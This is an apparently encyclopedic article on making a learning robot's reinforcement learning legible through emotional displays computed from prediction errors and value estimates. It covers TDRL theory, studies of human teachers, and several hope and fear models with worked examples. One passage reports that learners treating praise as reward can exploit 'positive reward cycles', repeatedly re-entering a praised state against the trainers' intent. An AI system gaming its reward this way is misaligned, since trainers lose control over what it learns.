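# Emotional displays by learning robots and agents as a way to make their learning understandable to people

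## How a robot learns from reward, and why its learning is hard to watch

An emotional display is a face, posture, light, sound or utterance that people can read as an emotion. Some robots and software agents that learn by trial and error produce such displays from the numbers they learn with. For example, a robot might smile when a result is better than it estimated and frown when the result is worse. The display is not evidence either way about whether the robot feels anything. It is meant to let people who cannot read the numbers follow the learning and, if they are training the robot, respond sensibly. The research combines machine learning, the psychology of emotion and human-robot interaction. Joost Broekens, a computer scientist at Leiden University, is a frequent contributor. His TDRL theory of emotion treats emotions as manifestations of the errors a learner makes in predicting reward.

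### Learning from reward

Suppose a service robot has just arrived in a flat and has to learn to fetch a drink. Its state is its current situation, which here means the room it is in and whether it is carrying a drink. In each state it can choose between actions, such as going through one door or another. After each action it receives a reward, which is a number, perhaps +20 for handing over the drink and −1 for every move, so longer routes earn less reward in total. The robot isn't told where the kitchen is, so it has to learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. This is called reinforcement learning (RL). The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

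Immediate reward is a poor guide to which move is better, since moving towards the kitchen and moving away from it both earn −1. The robot therefore keeps a value estimate, or Q-value, for each action in each state. This is its current estimate of all the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, the 20 points for the drink count in full if the next action earns them and as 16.2 if they come two steps later.

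At the start the estimates can be arbitrary, and learning consists in repairing them. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, give the standard rule for Q-learning, one of the best-known RL algorithms:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × TD

TD = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action the robot took, r is the reward that followed, s′ is the resulting state, and a′ is an action available in s′. The "max" takes the highest value estimate among those actions. TD is the temporal difference error, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the robot's value estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the robot corrects in each update.

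Suppose the robot is in the hallway and its estimate for going through the kitchen door is 4. It goes through and gets a reward of −1 for the move. In the kitchen, its best action has an estimate of 10, so the error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 4. With α at 0.5, the new estimate for the kitchen door is 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, and the robot is more likely to go that way next time.

A sister algorithm, SARSA, replaces the best available next action with the one the robot actually takes:

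TD = r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If the robot reaches the kitchen and then tries the oven door, an action it rates at only 2, the error for the previous step becomes −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −3.2. So the same trip to the kitchen gives a positive error under Q-learning and a negative one under SARSA. A face that displayed this error would smile on the Q-learning robot and frown on the SARSA robot, although both had made the same movements.

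The errors shrink over many trips. Broekens and Chetouani plot them for a Q-learning agent in a ten-by-ten maze, with γ at 0.7 and a reward of 5 at the goal, and they become smaller and rarer as the estimates settle. Learning has converged when the estimates stop changing. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, note that Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if the learning rate and exploration meet certain requirements. But a robot that found a long way round by the balcony and then stopped trying other doors would also end up with stable estimates, so convergence alone doesn't show that a robot has found the best route.

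### Exploring, or wrong?

To avoid that, a robot has to take some actions it does not currently rate highly. Trying actions to find out what they bring is called exploration, and taking the action with the highest estimate is called exploitation. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, list the usual ways of mixing the two. The simplest is epsilon-greedy, in which the robot picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best-rated one. Some designers lower ε as training goes on. Others use a "temperature" setting. When it is high, the robot chooses almost at random, and when it is low, the robot nearly always takes the best-rated action.

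A person watching the robot can see none of this. Broekens and Chetouani imagine an owner who unpacks a new robot and finds it moving about the bedroom, apparently at random. She thinks it is lost and steers it back to the living room, but it returns to the bedroom. The dealer tells her by phone that the robot is exploring, which is normal. She still cannot tell how long the exploring will last, or whether the robot really will be lost next time.

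Suppose two such robots are in the living room, and both estimate the value of the hallway door at 6. The first rates the bedroom door at 1 but goes through it anyway because its exploration rule makes it try a lower-rated option. The second wrongly rates the bedroom door at 7 and goes through it because that looks like the best choice. To someone watching from the sofa, the two movements look identical. The first robot needs no help because it already rates the better door higher. The second will keep making the mistake until its estimate changes, and a person could usefully correct it.

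Broekens and Chetouani state that the difference between exploring and acting on a wrong estimate is not observable. That seems right for a single action, but it is probably too strong for longer observation, since a robot that explores at random one time in ten will mostly take the hallway, and one with a wrong estimate will mostly not. Few owners will watch long enough to count, though, and early in training nearly every action may be exploration. A robot that explores out of built-in curiosity, like the one in their story, also returns to the same room on purpose for as long as there is something to learn there.

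### What a teacher does with a misreading

This confusion matters more when people also teach the robot. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person supplies rewards, corrections or guidance during training, which can cut the number of trials a robot needs. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, places this method within a wider field and sorts teachers' signals into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations (good or bad, or a score) and rankings of one attempt against another. Evaluations are the easiest to give, but they are prone to inconsistency because different people, or the same person when attention slips, can judge similar actions differently.

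Some of that inconsistency has a pattern. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. The dog then behaved according to its label for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the experimenters looked at how people rated its first step on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

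| How the dog had behaved before | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not. The ratings varied a lot within each group, but the bad-dog group clearly differed from the other two.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable way to teach, and that a quantity called the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), describes it well. V(s) is the reward to expect from state s if the learner keeps following its present policy, and Q(s, a) is the true value of the action under that policy, not the robot's estimate. Suppose that in the flat, the route to the kitchen by the balcony is worth 2, the one through the dining room 5 and the one down the hallway 8. A trip through the dining room has an advantage of about +3 for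 a robot that nearly always goes by the balcony, and so deserves praise, but about −3 for a robot that nearly always takes the hallway. To get the sign right, the teacher has to know what the robot usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues write that a trainer would need to "peer inside" the learner to know this, and in practice has to estimate the policy from its actions.

If the learner's value estimates are accurate, the temporal difference error equals the advantage on average. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore uses the person's feedback in place of the error when it updates the policy. A teacher who misjudges the robot then pushes its policy the wrong way. The dog experiment shows that feedback depends on what the trainer believes about the learner. It doesn't directly test the harm from a mistaken belief, because the experimenters told people how good the dog was instead of leaving them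 to judge. That harm is an inference from the result, though it follows closely.

Other learners treat feedback as ordinary reward to collect, so a robot that is praised each time it enters the kitchen may earn the most by repeatedly leaving and coming back. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such "positive reward cycles" led to behaviour that the trainers did not intend.

A trainer's silence is hard to interpret too. Trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which Akalin and Loutfi attribute to boredom or fatigue. MacGlashan and colleagues offer another explanation, that people stop praising what the learner already does well. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked after each video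 how they would help, collecting 204 answers. Some people described deliberately holding back as a way of teaching, to let the robot become independent or to test whether it had finished learning. The researchers concluded that people would step in when the robot's behaviour clashed with their own mental model of the task or the robot, whatever the robot's actual state. Participants could not intervene and only described what they would do, so their answers are better evidence of what people intend than of how they teach in practice.

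### Four meanings of transparency

The usual proposed remedy is transparency, a word studies use for at least four things a person might be able to tell about a learning robot.

| What the person can tell | What it corresponds to in the learner | In the flat |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot will do next | The action its policy is about to select | It turns its head to the fridge before it moves |
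| Why | The estimates behind the choice, and whether the robot is exploring | It rates the hallway higher but is trying the bedroom |
| How far it has learned | The improvement in its estimates and policy so far | It needs eight moves where it used to need thirty |
| Whether it has finished | Whether its estimates have stopped changing | More trips would leave the estimates as they are |

A robot can show one of these without showing the others. Broekens and Chetouani describe an earlier agent that looked at the objects relevant to its next action. This helps people predict the action, but not tell whether it is an experiment or a mistake. Akalin and Loutfi report that people teaching a robot called Leonardo waited for it to make eye contact before they continued, because they took this to mean that it was ready. Eye contact helps a teacher with timing but doesn't show how good the robot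 has become.

People may also be unable to predict what a robot will do even when it is making progress. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, use the example of a robot arm that learns to assemble chairs. Its teacher wants to know whether it has learned to insert a leg correctly and whether it will break one once deployed. The teacher can only partly answer these questions by watching the arm work.

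The last two rows of the table are the easiest to confuse. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained the robots in the videos for *Can You See How I Learn?* to "convergence", which they defined as five successful attempts in a row. This is a sensible rule for making videos, but it measures only performance. A robot can deliver five drinks in a row while its estimates are still changing, and one whose estimates have settled may keep delivering by way of the balcony indefinitely. A teacher deciding when to stop needs to know both how well the robot performs and whether its estimates have settled.

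### Why emotion

In the psychology of emotion, appraisal is the assessment of what an event means for one's own goals, and emotions arise from this assessment. Moerland and colleagues give the example of anger, which arises when a person judges that a situation harms their goals, holds someone responsible for it, and feels at least some power to act. A temporal difference error is a simpler assessment of an event. It compares the outcome with a prediction of reward and does not include blame or power.

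The idea of showing that assessment on a robot's face comes from the way small children learn. Broekens and Chetouani cite developmental research showing that an infant's expressions let a caregiver see how its learning is going, and that the caregiver's expressions tell the infant how to interpret what has just happened. This exchange begins before the child can speak. In the first months the infant expresses little more than distress and pleasure, with joy and sadness appearing by three months and fear at seven or eight. If people can already read a learner this way, an untrained owner might be able to read a robot without knowing about Q-values. This part of their position paper is an argument from analogy, and it differs from the infant case in that someone has to decide which of the robot's internal values control its face.

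The temporal difference error is a promising candidate for the robot to display. In the earlier example, two robots went into the bedroom, one rating the door at 1 and the other at 7. If the reward there plus the discounted best estimate comes to 2, the first robot's error is +1 and the second's is −5. A face that showed the error would look mildly pleased on the robot that was exploring and distressed on the one that was wrong. The robot with the settled habit of going by the balcony would show nothing, because its predictions about that route are correct.

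## What people infer from a learning robot's behaviour alone

An emotional display is useful only if people learn something from it that they could not have worked out from the robot's behaviour alone. What people infer from behaviour is hard to study while they are teaching, because their feedback changes what the robot does next. Hilpert and colleagues avoided this problem in two studies by asking people to imagine themselves as the robot's teacher while only watching videos of it.

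### Watching without teaching

In the first study, researchers interviewed nine people, five of whom were students who had come across RL before. The participants watched videos of a Q-learning agent in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which a small elf has to cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. As they watched, they said aloud what they thought about the agent's learning. The interviewers also asked questions such as "What do you think is going on in the brain of the agent?" The researchers sorted the 264 resulting statements and found four recurring themes, which covered 127 of them.

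| Theme | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goals | 23 | "It is trying to avoid the ice" |
| Its knowledge | 36 | It has memorised which tiles to avoid |
| Its decision making | 50 | It follows a system, such as one down and one right |
| Its learning mechanisms | 18 | It is "mapping certain actions to certain states" |

Remarks about the agent's feelings were too rare to form a theme. This is a little surprising, since the agent was an elf and people were asked about its brain.

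For their second study, which was preregistered, Hilpert and colleagues recruited 34 people online and removed some features that might have encouraged comparisons with humans. In one task, a cone-shaped cleaning robot replaced the elf. It had to clean two patches of dirt in an eight-by-eight room and leave by the exit without breaking any vases. It again used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for every action in every situation. In the other task, a robot arm pushed a box of medicine across a table to a spot where a patient could reach it. The arm learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), in which one neural network chooses a continuous movement and another estimates its value. After a short introduction to RL and a description of each robot's rewards, people watched an early, a middle and a late clip of each robot and answered questions after every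 clip.

The researchers divided 816 written answers into 1,105 statements and found all four themes again for both robots. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the total works out at four answers per person per clip, apparently one for each theme, and people who are asked what a robot knows will say something about its knowledge. The second study is more useful for showing what people said within each theme and how well they judged the robots' progress.

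### Seeing progress

People thought both robots improved steadily from clip to clip. They rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the arm as the faster learner later, which matched the robots' actual reward curves. The rise in ratings proves little by itself, since anyone who knows they are watching a training run expects improvement, but that expectation doesn't explain why the two robots' ratings crossed over.

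In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked 37 people to train a virtual dog to reach a house by a path and keep out of the garden. The dog actually followed a script, going from never choosing the best step to always choosing it over seven "days". People's daily ratings of the dog's ability had a mean correlation of 0.95 with its real ability, but their ratings of its improvement since the day before had a mean correlation of only 0.44 with the real changes. In a longer version with 41 people, the figures were 0.93 and 0.49. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need to see more steps to judge improvement than to judge ability. Part of the gap is probably also arithmetic, because improvement is the difference between two days and so includes the errors from both.

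The 37 trainers could see that the dog was getting better, but they did not realise that their feedback had no effect. When asked how responsive the dog had been to their feedback, none chose "not responsive at all", and all rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale as trainers.

These studies also made progress unusually easy to see. The cleaning robot trained for 10,000 attempts, and the researchers made a 94-second video from versions of its policy saved every 500 attempts. An owner at home would have to sit through the attempts in between. The dog and both robots all eventually succeeded, so nobody had to judge a learner that had settled on a bad route, like the robot that always goes by the balcony.

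### Goals and thoughts that the robot does not have

People were less accurate about what was going on inside the robots. One inference from the interviews was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. In the second study, someone thought the arm wanted to place the medicine safely, even though participants had read that its reward depended on distances and on delivering the box. A robot that avoids holes because it earns nothing by falling in looks just like one that values safety, until a situation arises in which they would act differently. Someone who has watched the drinks robot steer round the cat may assume that it cares about the cat, when it steers round only because a collision would slow it down.

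People also credited the robots with more thinking than the robots actually did. One person in the interviews imagined the agent remembering that it had moved to a certain tile and found a lake there. A tabular Q-learner stores only a lower value for that move, not a record of the event. Someone in the second study thought the robot had split the room into quadrants and worked through them from right to left. The researchers found only 8 explicit descriptions of machine learning or RL, even though everyone had read the introduction. They consider it a key limitation that 26 of the 34 people were men, because men and women differ in how readily they see machines in human terms.

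Some people described the robots' decisions as random, as discovery or as trial and error, and the researchers grouped these answers as "undirected" decision making. None of these descriptions distinguishes a robot that tries a door it rates poorly from one that wrongly rates the door highly. By the last clip, people had almost stopped saying that the robots lacked knowledge or were trying to learn about their surroundings. That was reasonable for these two robots, but people would probably respond the same way to any robot whose movements had become regular.

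### Praise as a message

People's picture of the learner also affects how they reward it. A Q-learner treats reward as a quantity to collect. Ho and colleagues asked whether people teach as if they had that kind of learner in front of them, or one that reads praise as a message about what the teacher wants. They modelled the message-reading learner with Bayes' rule:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

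Here π* is a policy that the teacher might have in mind, h is the history so far, and f₁ is the feedback that followed action a₁ in state s₁. Suppose a dog thinks it should either take the path or cross the garden, and at first considers the two equally likely. It expects praise nine times in ten for a right step and one time in ten for a wrong step. If it steps along the path and gets praise, the probability of "path" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A second praised step along the path raises it to about 0.99. The dog has then understood what the teacher wants and, unlike a learner that tries to collect praise, has no reason to go back for more praise.

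Ho and colleagues then had people train both kinds of learner, in three experiments with 180 people each. People managed to teach every learner to keep to the path. They easily taught the message-reading learners to finish by going into the house, but often failed with the reward-collecting ones. A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival and punished wrong steps succeeded with every kind of learner, so the task itself did not cause the failures. People did not cut back their praise for intermediate steps when a learner was exploiting it. People think in the same way about punishing each other. In experiments reported in *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, they expected a punishment that carried a message but imposed no cost to work as well as a costly one.

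People do not all use praise and punishment in the same way. In an experiment on single steps, 15 of 39 people tended to praise steps in the right direction and punish the others. Another 16 tended to praise any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house.

The dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues showed that people's feedback also depends on what the learner usually does. A learner that reads praise only as "correct" would misunderstand the praise people gave a bad dog for its detour, because they never wanted the detour. The feedback makes sense if praise can also mean "better than before".

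If that is what praise means, praise should fade as a good habit forms. In the formula for the advantage, V(s) is the average of the actions' values, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. If the hallway route is again worth 8 and the balcony route 2, V(s) is 5 for a robot that takes each half the time, and the hallway has an advantage of 3. Once the robot takes the hallway nine times in ten, V(s) is 7.4 and the advantage is 0.6. When it always takes the hallway, the advantage is zero. MacGlashan and colleagues call this diminishing returns and consider it useful because the trainer can gradually stop without announcing that training is over.

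The results from Ho and colleagues agree with this only in part. Praise for correct steps along the path declined from day to day, but it was still at about 0.43, on a scale where 0.5 meant "Good dog!", after the dog had done the whole task perfectly for seven days. So the advantage predicts the direction in which praise changes better than it predicts the amount. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the COACH algorithm can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback follows the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for this and two other kinds of feedback.

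### What observers would do about it

The 34 people who watched the cleaning robot and the arm also wrote down how they would help. Hilpert and colleagues used their answers to build a framework called TOSS (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies). One person noticed that the arm sometimes moved dramatically sideways, and would have encouraged shorter, more precise movements. The sideways movement is the trigger, precision is the objective, and the advice is the signal. The strategy is the teacher's overall approach, in this case coaching the robot while it works. Some triggers came from comparing the robot's behaviour with what the task required ("it fails to even touch the box"), and others from comparing it with the robot's own past ("the robots aim has improved a lot"). Comparison with past behaviour seems to have guided feedback in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues.

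Some people wanted to tell the cleaning robot where the dirt and the vases were, or to give it a map, but a tabular Q-learner cannot use this information. Others wanted to change the robot or the room instead of coaching the robot, by adding sensors or a gripper, or putting out fewer vases. One wrote that the robot "needs to be programmed to learn from its mistakes", although both robots in the study were already doing that.

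Hilpert and colleagues suggest that people switch to re-engineering once they think a robot has reached the limit of what coaching can achieve. If so, a teacher who wrongly believes that a robot is stuck may stop teaching it. The framework is exploratory. One researcher did the main coding and 26 people checked the result in a workshop, but nobody has tested it on people teaching a live robot.

### Where a display could help

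People can already see whether a robot succeeds and roughly how good it is, so they learn little from a smile each time it delivers a drink. The wish for a robot that learns from its mistakes suggests that a display would be more useful for showing when the robot corrects one. When a Q-learner makes a mistake, it corrects its value estimates, but its behaviour doesn't show this until it next faces the same choice. A display driven by the temporal difference error would show the correction as it happens. It could also help people tell whether the robot is exploring or wrong, as in the bedroom example, and if the display faded, they could infer that the estimates were settling.

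Such a display might let teachers see whether the robot is receiving their feedback. If praise counts as reward, praise that the robot did not predict produces a positive prediction error, and the robot visibly reacts. The people who trained the scripted dog could then have noticed that it never reacted to their praise.

A display would help less with mistaken ideas about what the robot wants or can use. A teacher could not tell from a facial expression that the robot cannot read a map, and a face could make misunderstandings about its goals worse. Suppose that breaking a vase ends the cleaning robot's attempt with no reward, and that the robot had estimated the value of that step at 0.6. The error is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and the robot frowns. Someone who already thinks the robot wants to be careful will probably take the frown as regret about the vase, when the error reflects only the loss of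 the reward the robot had predicted.

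## Computing emotions from prediction errors and value estimates

To make a learning robot display an emotion, a designer has to pick one of its internal numbers and an expression to go with it. Designers have not agreed on either choice. In the models in Moerland and colleagues' survey, fear has represented pain, growing punishment, the worst value estimate a robot ever gave a place, and an expected turn for the worse. An owner who had learned to read fear on one of these robots would misread it on the others.

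### Signals from inside the learner

Broekens and Chetouani argue that an emotional display can make a robot's learning transparent only if the emotion comes from the robot's rewards or value estimates, or from something derived from them. Otherwise the robot will not show the right emotion at the right time and strength. For example, a robot programmed to look frustrated whenever it hits a wall will look just as frustrated after a thousand harmless bumps, regardless of what it has learned. They also want a method that works for any task, and every robot that learns by updating value estimates has rewards, estimates and errors.

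They illustrate this by retelling the story of the owner who finds her new robot wandering about the bedroom. This time the robot shows its errors. It looks joyful in the bedroom, so she assumes it is learning something there. When she steers it towards the living room, it shows distress, and when she keeps pushing, it shows fear. She lets go, and it returns to the bedroom looking happy. Later she asks for a drink. The robot shows hope and leaves the bedroom, and she concludes it was never lost.

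The robot in the story is driven by curiosity, so it rewards itself for reducing its uncertainty about the flat. The bedroom is still unfamiliar, so exploring it produces positive prediction errors. When the robot is steered away, it gains less new information than it predicted, which causes its distress. Its fear reflects the further negative errors it anticipates. When the owner asks for a drink, the robot switches to the reward for its task and predicts about a 50 per cent chance of a very high reward.

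The example depends heavily on the curiosity reward. A robot that earns reward only for drinks, and explores by occasionally picking a random action, gets no reward in the bedroom. If it had correctly estimated the bedroom's value, its prediction error there is zero and its face stays blank. The owner could infer that the robot's estimate was right if she knew what a blank face meant, but she would see no sign of learning. The meaning of joy also changes halfway through the story. At first it means that the robot is finding things out, and later that the task is going well, but the robot's face doesn't show the change.

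### Four sources of emotion

The survey by Moerland and colleagues covers 52 papers and sorts the sources of a robot's emotion into four groups.

| Source | What produces the emotion | A drinks robot might look |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostasis and external rewards | An internal need, such as energy, moves away from its target level | Sad when its battery is low |
| Appraisal and intrinsic motivation | A general assessment of the event, such as how novel it is | Surprised when a door leads somewhere unexpected |
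| Reward and value | The rewards, the value estimates or the errors in them | Joyful when a trip goes better than it estimated |
| Hard-wired links | A sensor reading | Frustrated when it bumps into the table |

Broekens and Chetouani choose reward and value because the other three need something beyond the basic learning method, such as a list of needs or a set of rules about collisions.

Models in the survey compute emotions from reward and value in several ways. Some use the reward itself as the emotion. A robot that receives a reward of −1 for each move would then frown all the way to the kitchen and smile when it arrived, no matter how well it had learned the route. Others compare the average reward of recent steps with the long-run average, which shows whether the robot has been doing better than usual. Still others use the value estimate or the temporal difference error.

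Prediction error has a practical advantage over raw value as a basis for emotions. Suppose one designer gives a robot 20 points for delivering a drink, while another gives nothing for the drink and −1 for each move. Both robots should learn the shortest route, but the second robot's value estimates are negative everywhere along it. If negative value meant fear, that robot would look afraid even when it took the shortest route. Moerland and colleagues point out that models based on the error are robust when a designer shifts all the rewards by a constant, and that models based on value are not.

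### Joy, distress, hope and fear

The TDRL theory builds on the error. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that different emotions correspond to different ways of arriving at a temporal difference error. The four basic definitions are:

- Joy = TD, if TD > 0
- Distress = TD, if TD < 0
- Hope = an anticipated positive TD
- Fear = an anticipated negative TD

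Joy and distress concern what has just happened, and hope and fear concern what might happen. Broekens and Chetouani add that they use the four words as names for these computations, which do not cover everything psychologists mean by them.

The argument for the theory is largely that emotions and prediction errors are similar. Both follow an event that turns out well or badly for the individual, change what the individual does later, and help it do well in the long run. Both also fade with repetition, as when a joke gets less funny. These similarities make it reasonable to display the error as joy or distress, which is a weaker claim than that the error is an emotion.

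In Broekens's account, fear requires a model of the world, meaning knowledge of what each action is likely to lead to. For example, his six-year-old son climbs rocks without fear, but his wife is afraid when she holds the boy at the edge of a ravine, although the climbing is objectively more dangerous. She can imagine him falling, which would make her situation drastically worse, while the boy does not look that far ahead. A plain Q-learner has no model of the world, so it can show joy and distress but neither hope nor fear.

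The account also implies that fear fades as a habit forms, because once someone's value estimates reflect the danger, imagining the path no longer lowers them.

Broekens excludes surprise from the theory because an event can be surprising without being good or bad, and he treats pain as closer to a reward signal than to an emotion. A robot built strictly on the theory therefore has no expression for an event that is unexpected but makes no difference. He does include disappointment and relief, which reflect how an earlier hope or fear turned out. In *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret*, Broekens and Dai (2019) extended the approach to regret, which people feel when another choice would have turned out better.

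### A drink, five trips and an empty fridge

A small example shows how a face driven by these definitions would behave. The robot learns to go to the kitchen, which earns no reward, and then to take a drink from the fridge, which earns a reward of 5 and ends the trip. Moves carry no penalty this time. The discount factor is 0.7, the learning rate is 0.5, and all estimates start at 0.

| Trip | Error on going to the kitchen | Error on taking the drink | Estimate for the fridge afterwards |
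|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 4.375 |
| 4 | 1.3125 | 0.625 | 4.6875 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.3125 | 4.84375 |

The robot's joy halves on each trip to the fridge, although the drink is the same. By trip 5 it barely smiles. Someone who thinks the smile shows how good the result is will conclude that the robot is losing interest, when it has nearly finished learning.

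The joy also moves earlier in the trip. On trip 1 the robot enters the kitchen with a blank face because it has not yet learned that the kitchen has any value. From trip 2 on, it smiles as it enters. On trip 3 it shows more joy at reaching the kitchen than at getting the drink, because its estimate for the first step lags behind. Few owners would guess this reason.

Suppose someone empties the fridge before trip 6. The robot makes the same two moves. It still shows a little joy on entering the kitchen, where the error is about 0.55. At the fridge it gets nothing, so the error is 0 − 4.84 = −4.84, and it shows distress almost as strong as its first joy.

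The robot's estimate for the fridge is now 2.42. If its other options are still at 0, it will go back to the fridge on trip 7, and an owner who watched only its movements would think it had learned nothing from the empty shelf. The display shows that the estimate has already dropped. On trip 7 the distress begins at the kitchen door, with an error of −1.42, because the kitchen turns out to be worth less than the robot had estimated.

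### Two ways to compute hope and fear

In *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker presented the first version of the model. It computed joy and distress from the learning update, and hope and fear from the value of the current state, without looking ahead. A positive value meant hope and a negative value meant fear. The same three researchers developed the idea at greater length in *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015). Broekens explains elsewhere that they based hope and fear on a state's learned value because it signals a coming gain or loss, as those emotions do.

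In the drinks example, this version gives the robot no hope at the start of trips 1 and 2. Its starting hope then rises to 0.875 on trip 3, 1.75 on trip 4 and 2.41 on trip 5, and levels off at 3.5 if the drinks keep coming. Joy therefore appears before hope, as Jacobs and colleagues found in their simulations, and the robot ends up permanently hopeful but hardly ever joyful.

A year later, two of the three researchers criticised this version in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2016), arguing that a state's value averages over all the good and bad things that might follow, whereas people hope for or fear particular events. Suppose the robot is about to hand over a full glass. It has a 90% chance of succeeding, which earns a reward of 5, and a 10% chance of spilling the drink, which earns −5. The value of the situation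 is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4. In the 2015 version, the robot therefore has a hope of 4 and no fear, despite the risk of a spill.

The 2016 version looks at each possible future state s′ separately:

P(s′) × (R + γᵈ × V(s′) − V(s₀))

P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ from the present state s₀, given the robot's policy and the randomness of the environment. R is the discounted reward along the way, d is the number of steps, and V is the value of a state. The part in brackets is the temporal difference error the robot would have if it reached s′. Hope is the largest positive result among all future states, and fear is the most negative. If several paths lead to the same state, the model adds up their contributions.

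For the glass, hope is 0.9 × (5 − 4) = 0.9 and fear is 0.1 × (−5 − 4) = −0.9, so the robot's hope and fear are now equally strong. The robot could also state what it fears, because the calculation identifies the spill. Moerland and colleagues consider this important because they think people can make sense of a robot's hope or fear only if it can explain which event it anticipates.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Searching every path seven steps ahead in a simple taxi task with six actions would involve more than 300,000 paths. Moerland and colleagues instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and takes more samples of promising or little-explored actions. With 300 samples, it found the hope signal well. Fear was harder to find because a search that favours good actions tends to miss disasters. They therefore made the search choose actions at random one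 time in ten.

The researchers tested fear on a cliff walk, a grid where the agent's shortest way from start to goal led along the edge of a cliff. The reward was −1 for falling off, 0.02 for reaching the goal and −0.001 for every other step. The squares along the edge were slippery, with a 1 per cent chance of slipping in each direction, so the best policy was to keep one row further away. After learning had converged, the researchers measured the agent's fear at one to four squares from the cliff.

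Fear grew as the agent got closer to the cliff, but it also depended on how many futures the agent sampled and how far ahead it looked, which an observer could not see. An agent that sampled 100 futures, each four steps long, detected the cliff at every distance. With only 15 samples, or with a search two steps deep, it sometimes missed the cliff from three or four squares away. Two robots with the same knowledge could show different amounts of fear because one had a faster processor.

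The agent's fear also depended on how it explored. An epsilon-greedy agent became much more afraid at the edge, where a random move might take it over. An agent that preferred actions with higher estimates even when exploring never considered stepping off. It was more afraid further back, because it might wander onto the slippery squares. Fear in this model therefore partly reflects how the robot expects itself to behave, but an owner will probably look for a danger in the room.

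Hope could also be surprising. In the taxi task, the agent had to deliver a passenger, and the drop-off failed 30 per cent of the time. The agent first succeeded at around step 400 but showed no hope on its next trips, because no drop-off had failed yet and its model treated success as certain. A drop-off failed around step 500, and after that the agent showed hope whenever it approached the destination. In a version of Pacman, hope was highest just before corners, where the ghost might be, and low beside the pellet that the agent was almost sure to get.

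These results fit the definition, but they change what an owner can learn from the robot's hope. When the drinks robot has mastered its two steps, the 2015 version gives it a hope of 3.5 at the start of each trip. The 2016 version gives 0.7 × 5 − 3.5 = 0, because the robot predicts no change from what it already estimates. Hope means that a reward is coming in the 2015 version, and that things might turn out better than the average in the 2016 version. Most people use the word in a sense closer to the 2016 version, since few would say they hope for what they are certain to get. But a display that is blank whenever success is certain does not reassure a teacher who wants to know whether the robot is on its way to the drink.

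Moerland and colleagues judged the plausibility of the signals themselves and left tests with people for later. In early versions, they also set the penalty for falling too low relative to the penalty for each step. An agent some way from the cliff had detected it, but its fear signal came from the possibility of stepping back, which was a tiny but likely loss. Without an explanation, an observer would have mistaken this for fear of the cliff.

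### Fear as uncertainty

In *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*, Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues (2022) designed a humanoid robot that guesses a code of two coloured balls and learns from a person's ratings between −3 and 3. The robot shows joy or sadness in response to the ratings. While it points at a ball, it shows hope or fear depending on how certain it is about that action. They state that this differs from Broekens and Chetouani's use of hope and fear to express anticipation of a change for the better or worse.

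Their rule first measures how much the value estimate has changed relative to its old size:

D = |(new Q − old Q) / old Q|

If D is at most 0.1, a change of up to 10 per cent, the robot shows hope. If it is larger, the robot shows fear. The intensity depends on how much the temporal difference error has changed since the previous one:

ΔTD = |(new TD − old TD) / old TD|

| ΔTD | If the robot shows hope | If the robot shows fear |
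|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | High hope | Low fear |
| From 0.25 to below 0.5 | Medium hope | Medium fear |
| 0.5 or more | Low hope | High fear |

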